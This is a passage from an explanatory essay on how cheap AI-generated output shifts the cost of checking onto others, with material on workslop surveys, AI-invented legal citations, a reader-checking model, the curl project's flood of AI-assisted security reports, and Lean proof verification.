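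Checking can limit a whole economy in this way only if it speeds up less than production does. If AI made both ten times faster, the worker would complete ten times as many items and spend the same share of the week checking. People also have to need the checks. They can use a lot of work without a full check because its mistakes are harmless or soon become obvious. The argument is strongest for work such as medical research or bridge design, where a mistake can stay hidden for years and then do serious harm.

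Achim cites some early evidence from a survey of scientists by Codreanu and colleagues (2026). Among those who said AI saved them time, 46% spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. For the other 54%, checking took a quarter or less of the time saved.

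## Who ends up bearing the cost of checking

Scientists who check what their AI tools produce spend some of the time that the tools saved them. If they skip the check, they save more time, but a referee or reader has to do the work instead. Most people would say that the scientists should have checked. When content is easy to produce, the work of checking can shift to other people even though the scientists are still obliged to show that their claims are sound.

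### Who ought to show that a claim is sound

People who make a claim in an argument must usually support it. Roman law placed the burden of proof on the party who asserted something, and modern courts still generally expect plaintiffs to prove their case.

Saunders (2026), in *Anyone Can Make Knowledge Now, but Who Can Answer for It?*, argues that researchers followed this rule largely because work took so long to produce. Someone who had spent months on a manuscript usually knew its weak points better than anyone and could answer a referee's questions. In September 2026, nine senior mathematicians wrote down the norm that authors should understand their proofs, verify them and "take full responsibility for the content". They did so because AI can now produce mathematical arguments for people who can't understand or verify them.

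The burden of proof determines who loses if nobody provides evidence. Someone still has to judge whether the evidence provided is any good, as the editor had to with the sources in the careless flood article.

In everyday life, people follow a more trusting rule. A visitor who asks the way to the station doesn't ask for proof. The philosopher Thomas Reid argued in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764) that people have an inborn tendency to tell the truth and a matching tendency to believe others. Tyler Burge's *Content Preservation* (1993) similarly argues that we are entitled to accept what someone presents as true if we understand it and have no stronger reason not to. Without some entitlement like this, we would know very little, since most of what anyone knows about history, medicine or distant places came from other people.

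Elizabeth Fricker disagreed in *Against Gullibility* (1994), arguing that listeners may not simply presume that a speaker is trustworthy. They have to assess whether the speaker is sincere and knows the subject, although they usually do this quickly and with little conscious thought.

Sperber and colleagues (2010) argued in *Epistemic Vigilance* that people guard against being misinformed. They judge the source by its competence and good will, and the content by how well it fits what they already believe. Even young children prefer informants who have been right before. Sperber and colleagues held that people can trust by default and still be vigilant, and compared this to walking through a crowd, where we trust other people not to bump into us but watch for anyone careless.

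### How cheap production strains trust

Reid thought that telling the truth comes naturally and that lying takes effort. Burge took an intelligible message as a sign of a rational source, and a rational source as a sign of truth. Text generators weaken both arguments, because anyone can use them to produce an intelligible article, and a false article takes no more effort than a true one.

Neither Burge nor Fricker recommended trust when there is good reason for doubt, and a high base rate of unsound items is a good reason. If a publisher knows that 90% of submissions are unsound, Burge's principle no longer entitles the publisher's editors to believe a paper from an unknown author. They would need some evidence in the paper's favor, as Fricker always required.

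Listeners can look for signs of reliability in a speaker's manner, but readers have less evidence now that fluent prose and believable details are easy to produce. A source's name and track record are harder to fake, so readers have reason to rely on them more.

### Ignoring a claim without examining it

An overloaded checker can also ignore a claim. The journalist Christopher Hitchens defended this by arguing that claims made without evidence can be dismissed without evidence. A lack of evidence is a good reason not to use a claim, but not to conclude that it is false. If 5% of 200 unsupported bug reports are right, a company that treats them all as false is wrong about ten of them.

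The maxim also doesn't cover a claim that comes with evidence nobody has had time to read. The best reason for ignoring such a claim is that checking it probably wouldn't be worth the time. A magazine editor who discards an unsolicited article unread may lose a good article, but its author can send it elsewhere.

Ignoring a claim is harder to defend when the recipient has to act one way or the other. In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), William Clifford described a shipowner who suppressed his doubts about an old ship and sent it to sea, where it sank. The ship had to sail or stay in port, so by ignoring the doubts the owner in effect treated them as unfounded. A judge is in a similar position, because one side has to win. A company that ignores safety reports and then tells customers it knows of no danger has also failed to inquire.

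A group may fail to check a claim that is worth checking, even when each member has a good reason to ignore it. Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being true, would be worth $100 to each of 50 readers if it were, and takes $20 worth of time to check. A check is worth only $10 on average to each reader, so nobody checks. But if the readers shared the result, a single check would be worth an average of $500 to them as a group. Journals and fact-checking organizations exist partly to check claims once for everybody.

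### The cost shift as an externality

In economics, an externality is a cost that falls on someone other than the person who causes it, such as the harm from factory smoke. *AI Debt* (2026) applies the idea to people who pass on AI output without checking it enough, which leaves judges, teachers, reviewers and colleagues to check it. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* similarly describes low-effort papers as pollution. Such papers can damage the journals and databases that scientists share even if they aren't fraudulent.

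Suppose an employee uses AI to write a report and saves an hour by not checking it. If one colleague then spends an hour checking it, the company has saved no time. If six colleagues each check it separately, the company spends six hours to save one. Passing on the work can still save time overall, since a specialist might need only ten minutes for a check that would take the employee an hour. But the employee saves the same hour whether the colleague needs ten minutes or three hours, and so has little reason to consider the difference.

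Producers can also shift work to readers by explaining less. Saunders describes a simple model by the mathematician Terence Tao. Before AI, a hard problem takes six months to solve and another month to write up, which most authors are willing to spend. Tao then supposes that AI cuts the solving to a day but the writing only to three weeks. The number of solutions rises from 100 to 5,000, and the number of careful write-ups from 90 to 500. The other 90% of solutions are poorly written up, so readers have to work out what was left unexplained.

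Checkers can also pass the work on to others. In October 2025, arXiv stopped accepting review articles in computer science unless they had already passed peer review. The change saved its moderators work but relied on journals and conferences whose referees were short of time.

### Workslop

In September 2025, researchers at BetterUp, a coaching company, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab introduced the word "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to advance a task. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* describes their online survey of 1,150 full-time US desk workers, 40% of whom said they had received workslop in the past month. Respondents estimated that it made up 15.4% of the work they received.

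According to BetterUp's *The hidden cost of AI “workslop”*, recipients spent an average of 1 hour and 51 minutes on each item, about 20 minutes longer than the sender would have needed to do the work. If the sender spent no time on it, they saved about an hour and a half, which is less than the recipient lost.

BetterUp put the lost time at $186 a month for each affected employee. For a company with 10,000 workers, 40% of them affected, the annual cost would be:

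10,000 × 40% × $186 × 12 ≈ $9 million

Collins (2025), in *Is there an AI workslop problem?*, objected that the survey didn't compare work with AI to work before it. Colleagues sent each other poor reports then too, and people who use AI carelessly might have written something just as bad without it. The survey also asked only about bad AI-generated work, so it couldn't show whether people lost more time to it than they saved with good AI-generated work.

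The question covered anything that respondents believed was AI-generated and that was unhelpful, low-quality or apparently low-effort, so they had to guess both how the sender had made it and how hard the sender had tried. BetterUp sells coaching as a remedy, and one of its pages gives the sample size as both 1,004 and 1,150. The $9 million is therefore a rough estimate of the cost of the time people spend on poor work they attribute to AI, not a measure of AI's effect on productivity.

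de Fine Licht (2026), in *AI Workslop*, reports similar results from a representative survey by Liebscher and colleagues. In that survey, 37.6% of workers had received workslop in the past month, and those workers estimated that it took them about 3.3 hours a month. They had received it from about one in five of their close colleagues, which suggests that a minority of senders cause much of the trouble.

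Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,534 Microsoft workers for *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, and 187 of them said that AI had moved work downstream to the people who receive it. The paper also cites evidence that people who disclose their use of AI are seen as less competent and less trustworthy. Senders therefore have a reason not to disclose it, which makes it harder for recipients to judge how carefully to check.

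Senders face some consequences too. In BetterUp's survey, about half of recipients thought the sender less capable, and 32% were less inclined to work with that person again. However, de Fine Licht points out that poor AI output doesn't show how hard the sender tried. A conscientious employee may have lacked the time or subject knowledge to notice the mistakes. De Fine Licht concludes that sending workslop is wrong when it imposes a substantial burden that the sender could reasonably have prevented, but that managers share the responsibility because they set workloads and deadlines. In the BetterUp survey, 41% of employees said their leaders had encouraged them to use AI without explaining how or why.

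### Invented citations in court

Lawyers are responsible for the filings they sign. If a lawyer files a brief without looking up citations that an AI system invented, opposing counsel and the judge have to search for court decisions that do not exist. Judges have complained that this distracts them from the merits of their cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025).

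The French researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material, usually citations. It contained 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and stood at 117 a little over halfway through the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI tools and doesn't consider the total large.

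The decline may be smaller than it looks, because some decisions reach the database late. The database listed about 712 cases at the end of December 2025. If the quarterly counts cover the whole database, it now has 944 cases from before 2026, so Charlotin added more than 200 of those after 2025 ended. We also don't know how many invented citations courts never noticed.

The remaining errors may also take longer to find. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, cites a US appeals court's observation that the problem is now often false quotations or misstatements of law. A quick search can show whether a case exists, but someone has to open the decision and read it to find a false quotation. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* tested eight generations of free ChatGPT models, including GPT-5.1, on about 100 legal drafting tasks. The newer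 models gave more citations per document and drew on less familiar cases, which can take longer to check.

Courts can make the filer pay some of the cost of checking. A federal judge in Massachusetts barred a California lawyer from a case and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's legal costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. In April 2026, the Supreme Court of Alabama ordered a lawyer to pay $17,200, which included doubled costs. Unlike an ordinary fine, which only punishes the filer, such orders compensate the opponent who did the checking.

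Most filers pay much less or nothing. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analyzed the 1,492 American cases in Charlotin's database on October 12, 2026. Of these, 885 involved people representing themselves, who often received only a warning, and 587 involved lawyers. A dollar amount appeared in 158 (27%) of the lawyers' cases, with a median of $3,000, and 116 of the lawyers' cases resulted in a professional sanction.

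Suppose checking the citations in a brief takes $300 of a lawyer's time. A lawyer who worries only about a $3,000 penalty gains by skipping the check unless the chance of being penalized for an invented citation is more than 10%. Many lawyers also fear suspension or public embarrassment, which gives them a stronger reason to check.

Penalties also don't pay for checks that find nothing wrong. If one filing in 50 contains an invented citation and each check costs $100 in time, finding one costs $5,000 on average. The guilty filer might reimburse the last $100, but nobody reimburses the other $4,900. Courts can avoid some of this work by making filers check first. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a state court rule that requires filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited".

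Judges have also begun to express frustration with lawyers who did not make the mistakes themselves, according to an *ABA Journal* article that Currier (2026) reposted. The duty to catch invented citations may therefore be spreading beyond the people who file them.

### Kuhle's rule for what to read

Readers of research usually can't charge authors for checking their papers, but they can choose which papers to check. *AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) models readers who have limited time and know each author's reliability, meaning the probability that the author's paper is correct. Readers can ignore a paper, check it, or trust it without checking. A check always reveals whether the paper is correct.

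Suppose a correct result is worth 1 to the reader, relying on an incorrect one costs 2, and a check costs *c*. For an author with reliability *r*, the average payoffs are:

- ignoring the paper: 0
- checking it: *r* − *c*
- trusting it: *r* − 2(1 − *r*)

Suppose a reader gains 1 from using correct content and loses 2 from using wrong content, and a check that catches every error takes effort worth 0.2. If the author is right 60% of the time, the reader gains 0.4 on average by checking and loses 0.2 by trusting, so the reader should check. If the author is right 95% of the time, the average gain is 0.75 from checking and 0.85 from trusting, so the reader should trust.

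Checking is better than ignoring when *r* is greater than *c*, and better than trusting when *r* is less than 1 − *c*/2, so the range of authors worth checking shrinks from both ends as *c* rises. The last two columns of the table assume that authors' reliabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and that each author writes one paper.

| Cost of a check | Ignore authors below | Check authors between | Trust authors above | Unsound share of papers used | Share of sound papers ignored |
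|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 and 0.9 | 0.9 | 1% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.75 | 0.75 | 8% | 25% |
| 0.67 | 0.67 | none | 0.67 | 17% | 44% |

In this model, readers check nobody when a check costs two thirds or more. They still shouldn't trust everyone, because trusting an author whose reliability is below two thirds does more harm than good on average.

Readers who check a paper give up whatever else they could have done with the time. When writing takes less effort, authors write more papers, which compete for the same amount of readers' time. Readers check as many papers as before, but a smaller share of the total. As the effort needed to write a paper approaches zero, that share approaches zero too, and readers decide almost entirely by reputation.

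Which authors readers check depends on the ratio:

readers' total time × cost of writing / time needed per check

Readers check a wider range of authors when this ratio rises. If readers' total time stays the same, the range widens only if the time needed per check falls by a larger proportion than the cost of writing. In Kuhle's main example, readers initially check authors whose reliability is between about 0.35 and 0.82. Halving the cost of writing narrows the range to between 0.51 and 0.74. But if the time needed per check also falls to a quarter, readers can check every paper. Doubling readers' total time instead would only cancel out the halved cost of writing.

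Kuhle also uses the model to describe journals, which reject some papers without review, send others to referees and check established authors' work less closely. In the model, each author's reliability is fixed and known. In reality, authors whose work nobody checks have less reason to be careful, so they may become less reliable while keeping their reputations. Kuhle extends the model to AI summaries and AI reviewers, which a later section covers.

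### Known authors and newcomers

Reputation already influenced referees before ChatGPT. Huber and colleagues (2022) invited more than 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper by a Nobel laureate and a little-known junior researcher. Kuhle reports that rejection was recommended by 23% of referees who saw only the laureate's name, 48% of those who saw no name, and 65% of those who saw only the junior author's.

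The paper was the same, so its quality can't explain the difference. A famous name may be reasonable evidence about parts of a paper that a referee can't check. But a full check would give the same verdict whoever the author was, so these referees did much less than a full check. The experiment used only one paper and one pair of authors, and it can't show whether referees rely more on names when papers are easier to write.

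Judging work by reputation takes little time, and a long record of sound work is harder to fake than a well-written paper. Saunders expects people to fall back on reputation wherever neither they nor a machine can check the work.

Newcomers can't earn a reputation without readers. Suppose a quarter of newcomers are strong and write sound papers 90% of the time, while the rest are weak and write sound papers 10% of the time. A reader who can't tell them apart should expect a newcomer's paper to be sound 30% of the time. If a check costs 0.5, a reader who follows Kuhle's rule will ignore all newcomers. The strong ones then can't show that they are strong, however good their next papers are.

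Kuhle's rule includes only the value of the paper at hand, but checking a newcomer's paper also helps readers judge whether the author's later papers are likely to be sound. In this example, checking the first paper loses 0.2 on average. There is a 30% chance that the paper is sound, which would raise the chance that the author is strong from 25% to 75%. Readers could then expect the author's next papers to be sound 70% of the time, and checking each of them would be worth 0.2. Averaged over all newcomers, this comes to 0.06 for each later paper, so the first check is worthwhile overall if the author writes at least four more. However, everyone who reads the later papers shares this benefit, while only one person does the work of the first check.

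Trusting known authors without checking their papers causes a different loss. In the last row of the table, 17% of the papers that readers use are unsound, although every author they trust is right at least two thirds of the time. Nobody discovers these errors by checking, so the authors' reputations don't suffer.

AI can make it easier for unknown authors to write papers without helping them find readers. Kusumegi and colleagues found that AI seems to have increased output most among researchers who probably write English as a second language. If readers respond to the extra papers by relying more on names they recognize, the less established of these researchers may have fewer people read their work even as they publish more.

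## One case followed through: security reports to curl, 2019 to 2026

Curl's developers estimate that phones, cars, televisions and online services contain about 30 billion copies of the data-transfer tool, so a serious flaw in it could harm many people. The case is unusually well documented because Stenberg, who founded the project almost 30 years ago, has described its security reports in many blog posts and weekly emails. Nearly all the figures come from him.

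In April 2019 the curl project began offering a bug bounty, a reward for anyone who reports a real security flaw, or vulnerability. It used HackerOne, a company that handles such reports for many organizations. Rewards ranged from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. The program had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities when it ended in January 2026, according to *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (Stenberg, 2026). Until 2025, the team confirmed more than 15% of the reports it received.

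Curl had always received some bad reports. In *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, Stenberg described "luck seekers" who searched the code for suspicious patterns and reported whatever they found without analyzing it, but they had never been a big problem. In 2025, the share of reports that the team could confirm fell below 5%.

Stenberg (2025) wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* that each report occupied three or four members of the security team for 30 minutes to three hours. Some members might have only three hours a week for curl, and eight reports had arrived in the previous week. If assessing a report takes four hours of work in total, the team spends about 27 hours for each vulnerability it confirms when 15% of reports are right, and 80 hours when 5% are.

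Because the team investigated every claim, its false-accept rate was probably close to zero. By the filter formula, it could receive mostly bad reports and still accept few of them, so the damage was mainly lost time.

AI was only part of the problem at that stage. Stenberg classed about 20% of the reports in the first half of 2025 as AI slop. Most of the others were also wrong or described ordinary bugs rather than vulnerabilities, though he suspected that AI had written some of those too.

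### A fabricated report

In May 2025 a HackerOne user called evilginx reported a flaw in how curl handled HTTP/3, the newest version of the protocol browsers use to fetch web pages. The user claimed that a malicious server could crash curl, and perhaps take over the computer running it, by sending two streams of data that each depended on the other.

The report, *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit* (evilginx, 2025), looked like the work of a professional. It included instructions for setting up the server, the server's code, a script to launch the attack, and output from a debugger (a tool for examining a program when it crashes). The details matched each other. The server's code sent long runs of the letter A, and the debugger output showed part of the processor filled with that letter. The report ended with a rule for detecting the attack and advice on preventing it.

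But the function that supposedly crashed did not exist in curl, and the debugger session was fake. Stenberg told this story at a conference in February 2026 and admitted he had wasted far too much time on the report (Brockmeier, 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI*).

Temple recommends looking for decisive errors like the missing function, but a maintainer had to suspect the report before looking for one. The obvious way to check the report was to set up the server and run the attack. If curl didn't crash, the maintainer still had to work out whether the report was false or the setup was wrong. Asking the reporter often didn't help, because some reporters pasted the questions into a chatbot and sent back its apologies.

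The team tried several ways to discourage such reports. In May 2025 Stenberg announced that reporters would have to declare any use of AI and that the team would instantly ban anyone who sent slop. He added that the team had not yet seen a single valid report made with AI help (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Reporters admitted to using AI in three or four reports and then stopped admitting it. Banned users could open new accounts, and publicly shaming them helped only a little. Stenberg also considered charging a fee (discussed in a later section).

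### The end of the reward

The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. Stenberg thought most people who sent bad reports wanted the money, though many also seemed to believe what their AI tools had told them. The reward was at least $500 and a report took almost no work, so it was worth sending one even if it had only a 1% chance of being right.

At the same time, the project moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. Four days into February, Stenberg posted that ending the bounty might not make much difference. By February 25 the number of reports had dropped substantially, but in *curl security moves again*, Stenberg (2026) wondered whether people just hadn't found the new address yet. GitHub also lacked features the team needed, such as a way to publish invalid reports. On March 1 curl returned to HackerOne, still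 without offering a reward.

According to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), by late April reports were arriving about twice as often as in 2025, and the team was confirming 15% to 16% of them as vulnerabilities. More of the rest than before described real bugs. Almost every reporter now used AI.

| Period | Reports per week | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 2 | about 15% |
| First half of 2025 | about 2 | about 5% |
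| September 2025 | 3 to 4 | below 5% for the year |
| Spring 2026 | more than 7 | 15–16% |

The improvement lasted. In October, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that fabricated reports had been "practically gone" since spring. The project had received hundreds of reports in the previous few months, all involving AI to some extent.

### Why the reports improved

The reward ended just as AI tools were getting much better, so we can't tell from curl's record alone which change mattered more. When someone asked what the project had done to get better reports, Stenberg, posting as bagder (2026), replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".

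Other projects' experience mostly supports this. In an informal poll in April, people from more than two dozen other open-source projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend. The security company Wordfence still pays researchers for reports. Its *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) reports a 453% rise in submissions since October 2025. The share of reports whose submitters said they had used AI rose from 16% to about 66% over a tracking period that ended that spring.

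Money can't fully explain the earlier flood either. While reports to curl kept increasing, the volume stayed flat at some other programs that also paid bounties. An audience member at Stenberg's February talk described a 600% increase in poor reports at a project that had never offered a bounty.

In April 2026, HackerOne (2026) announced that submissions across its platform, which hosts many programs, had grown by 76% in a year, while the share it confirmed as exploitable had held steady at about 25%. For every 100 reports a year earlier, there were now 176, with valid reports rising from about 25 to 44 and invalid ones from about 75 to 132. The announcement was for a service that helps companies handle such reports, so HackerOne had an interest in emphasizing the surge.

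If the share of valid reports was steady across the platform, its collapse at curl in 2025 was not typical. *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026), an article by HackerOne's head of operations, calls January 2026 part of a "human-only" era and dates the start of AI-driven volume to February. curl had already been receiving AI-written reports for two years, so this can't be literally true, but it suggests that most programs had seen few of them. In the third quarter of 2026, HackerOne's volume was 130% higher than a year earlier. Lee reports that the proportion of useful reports was improving, but by then HackerOne had also begun verifying the identity of people who submit to bounty programs.

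Ending a reward can discourage bad reports, but it doesn't help anyone find real flaws. Compared with 2025, curl received reports at twice the rate and about three times the share were correct, so the team was confirming vulnerabilities about six times as fast. Better tools are the most plausible explanation for the increase. Ending the reward may still partly explain why fabricated reports disappeared, but nobody has separated its effect from that of better tools.

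### Better reports, more work

For every 100 reports in 2025, the team confirmed about five and turned down about 95. With twice as many reports and 15% confirmed, it confirms 30 and turns down 170. The share turned down has fallen from 95% to 85%, but the number has risen by 79%.

A confirmed vulnerability also takes more work than a rejected report. In *The pressure*, Stenberg lists the steps: verify the claim, judge how serious it is, write a fix, find out when the flaw entered the code, write a public advisory, and discuss all this with the reporter and the team. Suppose a rejected report takes four hours of work and a confirmed one takes 20. The 100 reports from 2025 then take 480 hours, and the 200 from 2026 take 1,280. If the confirmed share had stayed at 5% in 2026, they would have taken 960.

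Better reports therefore increased the team's workload, although in this example the team spends 43 hours per vulnerability fixed instead of 96. At curl, the share of bad reports fell while the workload rose, so neither can be used to measure the other.

The same thing seems to have happened elsewhere. According to HackerOne's *Security Research Report 2026*, organizations were fixing critical vulnerabilities 61% faster than two years earlier, yet their backlog of valid findings had grown by 131%. Better filtering can't reduce that backlog, because all the findings in it are valid.

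Security reports reached curl in waves. In his weekly email of May 18, 2026, Stenberg mentioned 18 that had arrived within 24 hours. Two years earlier, the project had received that many in two months. The team tried to assess the new reports quickly because it didn't know when the next such day would come. Stenberg, who already worked about 50 hours a week, was working more than ever and worried about the rest of the team.

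The project then stopped accepting security reports from July 1 to August 3, except from those with a paid support contract, as Stenberg announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026). In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), he wrote that the maintainers felt relieved within days and went back to work they had been neglecting. No company bought a contract to keep its access during the break. Stenberg took this to mean that commercial users weren't worried. They may also have expected to benefit from the team's work without paying for it.

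The maintainers expected a large number of reports when they reopened, but Stenberg wrote in an email on August 23 that only a few were coming in. By September 12, the team had cleared its queue and confirmed 13 vulnerabilities. Then another wave of reports arrived. On several days in October, the team received about ten new reports a day.

curl published 45 vulnerabilities between January and mid-September, Stenberg's email of September 18 reports, when the projection in May had been 55 for the whole year. It published 24 more on October 14, and on December 5 another 19 were waiting for a release four days later. That makes 88 in 2026, about as many as the bounty had produced in almost seven years.

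Most were minor, but one of the October flaws was the first the project had rated high severity since 2023, and the team released the new version early because of it (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). In the worst case, an attacker could have used it to run programs on someone else's computer, though only after a long series of unlikely events. Anthropic found the flaw, and the team would have missed it if Stenberg had followed some people's advice to ignore AI-assisted reports.

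### Handling minor reports in public

Software projects usually keep vulnerability reports secret until they have a fix, so that attackers can't use them. On October 26 curl stopped doing this for flaws of low or medium severity, and it now asks reporters to post them publicly on GitHub. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) called the change a survival strategy and wrote that all the key maintainers felt overloaded.

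Publishing a report lets more people share the work of assessing it, but doesn't reduce that work. Over 90% of recent submissions had quickly turned out to be below high severity, so the change made most of the work public. In *Scrutinize our assessments*, Stenberg (2026) explains that a maintainer first labels each report as awaiting assessment, and anyone can comment on whether the claim is right. The maintainers then label it as a low or medium vulnerability or as no vulnerability, and they reconsider if someone makes a convincing objection.

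Outsiders can also look for mistakes in the fixes. People had been using AI to search each new set of fixes for errors and related flaws as soon as curl announced it. The maintainers hoped these people would now find the problems before the release.

The drawback is that attackers learn about minor flaws earlier. A reporter might also post a serious flaw in public by mistake, but Stenberg considered this unlikely because reporters almost never understate their findings.

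The team had considered dismissing all low-severity reports, but a reporter whom curl turns away can appeal and get a CVE identifier, the official number for a vulnerability, from someone else. The team instead decided to demand more before accepting something as a vulnerability. Many AI-assisted reports described combinations of settings that no real user was likely to try.

### Forty-five findings from Anthropic

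In late October the project joined a program in which Anthropic scans important open-source software for flaws. On November 5 Anthropic sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities, 44 of which it rated as low severity and one as medium. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, posted them on GitHub over several days to spare the team, and reported the results:

| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 | 11% |
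| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The wrong one had the problem backwards, and the fix it proposed would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

Of the 45 findings, 89% were unsound as vulnerability claims, but 41 (91%) identified something the team wanted to fix. The bad share could therefore be 89% or 9%, depending on whether the checker was looking for vulnerabilities or for anything worth fixing. The 11% of findings that were sound vulnerability claims is also hard to compare with the 15% to 16% from spring, because the team had since raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability.

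The label on a report affects how much work it causes, because a possible vulnerability needs prompt assessment, while an ordinary bug can wait. The security company Aisle reported the two separately. Its engineers had spent about a year examining curl with AI tools and found 35 of its published vulnerabilities, more than any other group or person, according to *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026). In September they sent 160 other problems and made clear that these were not vulnerabilities. Most were genuine, and the maintainers fixed them in whatever order they liked, with no deadline (Stenberg, email of September 25).

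After seeing Anthropic's 45 findings, Stenberg wrote that the project might reconsider taking part if later findings were equally trivial. Anthropic sent 25 more in early December, all low severity, and the team postponed them until after its next release.

### Code contributions

Outsiders also submit code changes, known as pull requests, to curl, and these have caused less trouble than the security reports. Before a maintainer reviews a change, about 200 automated jobs build the program and test it in different configurations. If the change breaks something, its author can see the failure and fix it without taking up a maintainer's time. No such tests can determine whether a bug is a vulnerability, so a person had to do the first full check of a security report.

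Passing the tests doesn't show that a change is worth having or that its author understands it. AI-assisted pull requests rose steeply in the autumn of 2026, and their quality was mixed. Many contributors pasted in long AI-written explanations, and Stenberg suspected that some didn't understand their own changes. The project therefore limited each contributor to two open pull requests at a time, whether or not they used AI, according to Stenberg's email of October 24. Contributors now have to finish one change properly before sending a third. curl's disclosure policy also asks people to explain problems briefly in their own words.

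The project still welcomed the contributions. By December it had accepted code from more people in 2026 than in any previous year, including a record number of first-time authors. In an email of December 5, Stenberg attributed much of this to AI, which he said gave people the help and confidence to take part. AI tools help review the changes, but a maintainer still approves each one by hand, and Stenberg now spends more time on this.

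## Making checking cheaper

curl's automated tests show whether a code change breaks the program, but a maintainer still has to judge whether the change is worth having. Other automatic checks also take over part of a checker's work, and they differ in how much they settle. A proof checker can establish that a theorem follows from its assumptions. A program that looks up citations can establish only that the cited works exist. An AI reviewer can comment on almost anything in a paper, but some of its comments are wrong.

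### How a proof checker works

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Leonardo de Moura developed the first version at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that software was correct, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026).

In Lean, the author writes the theorem as a formal statement, followed by code that derives it. A small core program, the kernel, then checks every step and accepts it only if it follows, by one of a few logical rules, from an axiom, a definition or something already proved. If any step fails, Lean rejects the proof.

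To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, an author can write the numbers as 2*j* and 2*k*, where *j* and *k* are whole numbers, and then supply a whole number whose double is their sum. If the author supplies *j* + *k*, the proof checker Lean confirms that 2*j* + 2*k* = 2(*j* + *k*) and accepts the proof. It rejects *j* × *k*, even if the accompanying explanation is convincing.

Lean's false-accept rate is therefore close to zero. By the filter formula, nearly every proof it accepts is sound, even if 99.9% of the proofs submitted to it are not. But Lean rejects correct proofs that skip steps an expert could fill in, so the author has to write those steps out first.

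Formalizing a proof now takes far less work than it used to. In 2020, when the mathematician Johan Commelin considered putting a difficult proof by Peter Scholze into Lean, he thought it could take a year or more, Quanta Magazine (2021) reported. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra needed 17 hours to translate and verify a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. These were different proofs, so the two times don't measure the improvement exactly.

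### What a proof checker leaves to people

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, says that all the interesting zeros of a certain function lie on one line. If true, it would tell mathematicians a great deal about how prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof made with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that there was no paper, only Lean code.

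The code ran to about 17 million lines. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, describes how the groups that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, confirmed the proof within a day. Their checks correspond to four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted the week before:

| Question | Who or what answers it |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean? | People who read the statement |
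| Does the code compile? | Anyone who runs Lean on it |
| Does the code prove that statement, with no definitions changed? | A program that compares it with a trusted copy |
| Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean? | Other checkers, written independently |

Only the question about meaning needs human judgment. A mistake in the statement could make it trivial to prove. For example, the function has no zeros to the right of a certain point, so if someone accidentally wrote a statement that covered only that region, it would be easy to prove, and Lean would accept the proof.

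For the Riemann hypothesis this was unlikely, because Alpöge's proof used a statement already in Mathlib. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it the year before, so nobody had written it to suit this proof. Alpöge also proved a version that covers a larger family of functions, and the lines that state it were new. According to Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, the statements take up a little over twenty lines. People therefore had to read only those lines and the definitions they rely on carefully, and could leave the other 17 million lines to the computer.

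A Lean proof also doesn't have to explain anything. Alpöge said that written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading one at 50 pages every working day would take about 20 years. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected extracting the ideas to take years.

Supplying a readable paper with the Lean code doesn't fully solve this, because the two may differ. Torres describes a study by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but it doesn't verify the written argument, which is what people would learn from.

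Proof checkers such as Lean can verify only claims that can be stated formally, and the claims in an article about floods can't be. Even for a mathematical paper about journals, Lean can show that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but not that real journals satisfy those assumptions.

### Partial checks

A program can test parts of an item even when no complete check exists. Suppose a paper reports that 20 people rated something in whole numbers and that their average rating was 3.47. The ratings would have to add up to 69.4, which whole numbers can't do, so the paper contains an error. A program can run this test on thousands of papers in minutes. But an average of 3.45 would pass the test even if the ratings were invented.

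Looking up citations has the same limit because, as in court filings, a real source may not support the claim. This check has also become less useful, since Bichler and Gopal report that weak manuscripts now arrive with citations that pass automated checks.

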